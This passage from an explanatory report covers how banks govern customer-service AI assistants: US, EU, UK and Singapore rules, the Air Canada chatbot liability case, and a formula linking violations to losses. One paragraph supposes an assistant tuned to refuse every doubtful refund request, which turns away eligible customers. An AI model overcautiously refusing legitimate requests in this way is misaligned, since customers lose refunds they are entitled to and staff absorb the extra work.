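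Examiners have four illustrative risk tiers. According to Legal 500, the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the highest and customer communications that an agent initiates in the second. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists payment agents among the uses that may receive closer attention. An assistant that pays refunds on its own could therefore belong in either of the top two tiers, though the $50 limit and the ease of reversing a refund favour the second.

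The framework's language is permissive throughout, and Steptoe report that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The binding duties come from older laws, such as the US prohibition on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. A wrong statement about a fee can violate that prohibition whether a clerk or a language model wrote it.

### Rules and guidance elsewhere

The European Union has the most binding rules. Its AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with duties on documentation, human oversight and monitoring. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2, 2027. The duties would not apply to the refund assistant, because it doesn't decide who gets credit, but they could if the bank later let it approve overdraft limits. The act also requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system,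 unless it is obvious, and this applies to customer chatbots.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks to report a major incident in their information and communication technology within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Fuller reports must follow. It is doubtful that a misquoted fee counts, because DORA's definition requires an event that compromises the security of a network or information system. A leak of customer data fits much better. Under DORA's detailed rules, if incidents recur at least twice in six months from the same apparent cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident, the bank must treat them as one major incident. A bank that logs each occurrence separately could therefore fail to make a required report.

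The UK relies mainly on rules that don't mention language models. The binding Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This is much broader than any clause in a behaviour contract, so the customer charged three fees after a late wage payment might have a claim under it even though the assistant broke no clause. Complaint rules normally give a bank eight weeks to send its final response, and clause 7 helps it meet that deadline. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk are supervisory expectations aimed at banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital. Their definition of a model allows qualitative output, so a paragraph about an overdraft fee fits it more easily than the US definition.

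In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions, which included generative AI and agents. Such guidelines are not law, but the authority can consider how well a bank follows them when assessing it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies across all industries. It recommends defining an agent's limits and permissions as part of its design and allocating responsibility clearly within and outside the organisation. The clauses and owners in a behaviour contract serve similar purposes.

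The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, can't bind a bank. Its 2024 report on AI focused on dangers to the financial system, such as many banks depending on the same few suppliers. A fault in one widely used model could make hundreds of assistants misquote fees in the same week, and no single bank's contract would show how widespread the fault was. In 2025, the board also published a common format for reporting operational incidents, which is voluntary for authorities to adopt.

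### When a company answers for its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, concerns an airline, but the facts resemble a fee inquiry. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the date on his ticket. The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out such refunds after travel. Moffatt applied after his flight, but Air Canada did not give him the refund.

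British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, and that the customer had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada suggested that it could not be liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

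The case has limited legal weight because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and the law on negligent statements differs between countries. The chatbot probably did not use a large language model, given its date. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and a bank that wrongly tells a customer she has 90 days to claim a refund would struggle to distinguish its case from Air Canada's. Clause 1 covers only fee amounts, so the refund contract needs another clause for deadlines and conditions.

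In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business factors. A clause about what the bot may say would not have prevented this mistake. Under the Basel scheme, any resulting payment to staff would probably count as an employment-practices loss. The case is also a warning to banks that rely on employees to take over conversations from a bot but have cut those employees' jobs.

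US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited in American Banker. The count is not specific to banks, and it must have started very low, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover for such claims, so a bank may have to pay for its assistant's mistakes itself.

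### Paperwork and evidence against the bank

A sceptical lawyer could argue that a behaviour contract makes the bank's position worse. Every month the bank produces a signed record of its failures, such as ten missed complaints or 200 wrong fees. If a customer sues, her lawyer may obtain those records and argue that the bank knew about the fault and kept the assistant running. The contract can also set a stricter standard than the law, as clause 7 does by counting doubtful remarks as complaints. The customer's lawyer will then describe an ordinary lapse as a breach of the bank's own rules. The sceptic could add that the reports take up employees' time without preventing errors.

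In the earlier example, reviewers spent about 410 hours a month on alarms for one clause and found 950 violations. At an assumed $30 an hour, the bank spent about $13 to find each violation. If violations of a clause rarely cost anybody that much, the review doesn't pay for itself in avoided losses, and the bank should replace it with a sample unless it has another reason to keep the full review, such as a legal duty to customers.

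The argument about evidence is weaker. The bank usually keeps the conversations, and a customer can save her own copy, so evidence of violations can exist even if the bank does not count them. Having no record of violations did not help Air Canada. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Dated tests, named owners and timely corrections can help a bank prove that it took such care.

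That defence works only if the bank acts on what it records. The 97 unread error messages at Knight Capital became part of the regulator's case against the firm, and a year of ignored violation reports would be at least as damaging. A bank that has no staff to follow up on a clause should simplify the clause or withdraw the function it covers. Mayer Brown suggest that supplier agreements may limit legal remedies to material departures from an agent's limits while still requiring the supplier to report actions outside the agent's authority. A bank can do the same internally by requiring staff to report every violation but reserving serious consequences for material ones.

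### Do fewer violations mean smaller losses?

The link between violations and expected losses is simple to write down:

expected loss = Σ n_c × q_c × s_c

For each clause c, n_c is the number of violations, q_c is the share of them that cause a loss, and s_c is the average size of that loss. If the bank reduces n_c for one clause and nothing else changes, its expected loss cannot rise. The total number of violations is a much poorer guide to losses. Suppose that in a month the assistant transfers customers to staff too late 900 times, at no cost, and quotes the wrong fee 100 times, at a cost of $20 each time. The next version makes 300 late transfers and quotes 150 wrong fees. Total violations fall by 55%, but losses rise from $2,000 to $3,000.

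Reducing violations can move costs to another department. If the bank reduces wrong refunds by making the assistant refuse every doubtful request, eligible customers complain, and staff have to handle cases that the assistant used to settle. The bank therefore has to include staff time and wrongly refused refunds when it calculates what a clause has saved.

Some losses involve no violation. The case of the customer whose wages arrived late belongs in the operational-risk records even though the assistant complied with every clause of its contract. A few large events can also account for most of a bank's operational losses, and frequent small violations may not help much in predicting when the next large event will happen. Knight's old software, for example, did no harm for nine years before it ruined the firm in one morning.

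The experiments by Bhardwaj and by Xiao and colleagues did not compare a real bank's losses with and without a behaviour contract, so the fifth premise rests on the formula and on a bank's own estimates of q_c and s_c. The premise is most convincing where each violation has a direct cost, as with an ineligible refund, and least convincing for tone, where a violation may lead a customer to quietly leave.

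A large bank could test whether enforcing a clause reduces loss events by randomly assigning customers to two groups. Software would enforce the clause for the first group and only record violations for the second, with staff repairing any harm afterwards. This is acceptable for small refunds but not for leaks of personal data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of loss events, the bank would need to run the test long enough to expect about 46 events in the second group and 23 in the first. If the second group has two a month, that takes almost two years, during which the provider will probably replace the model.
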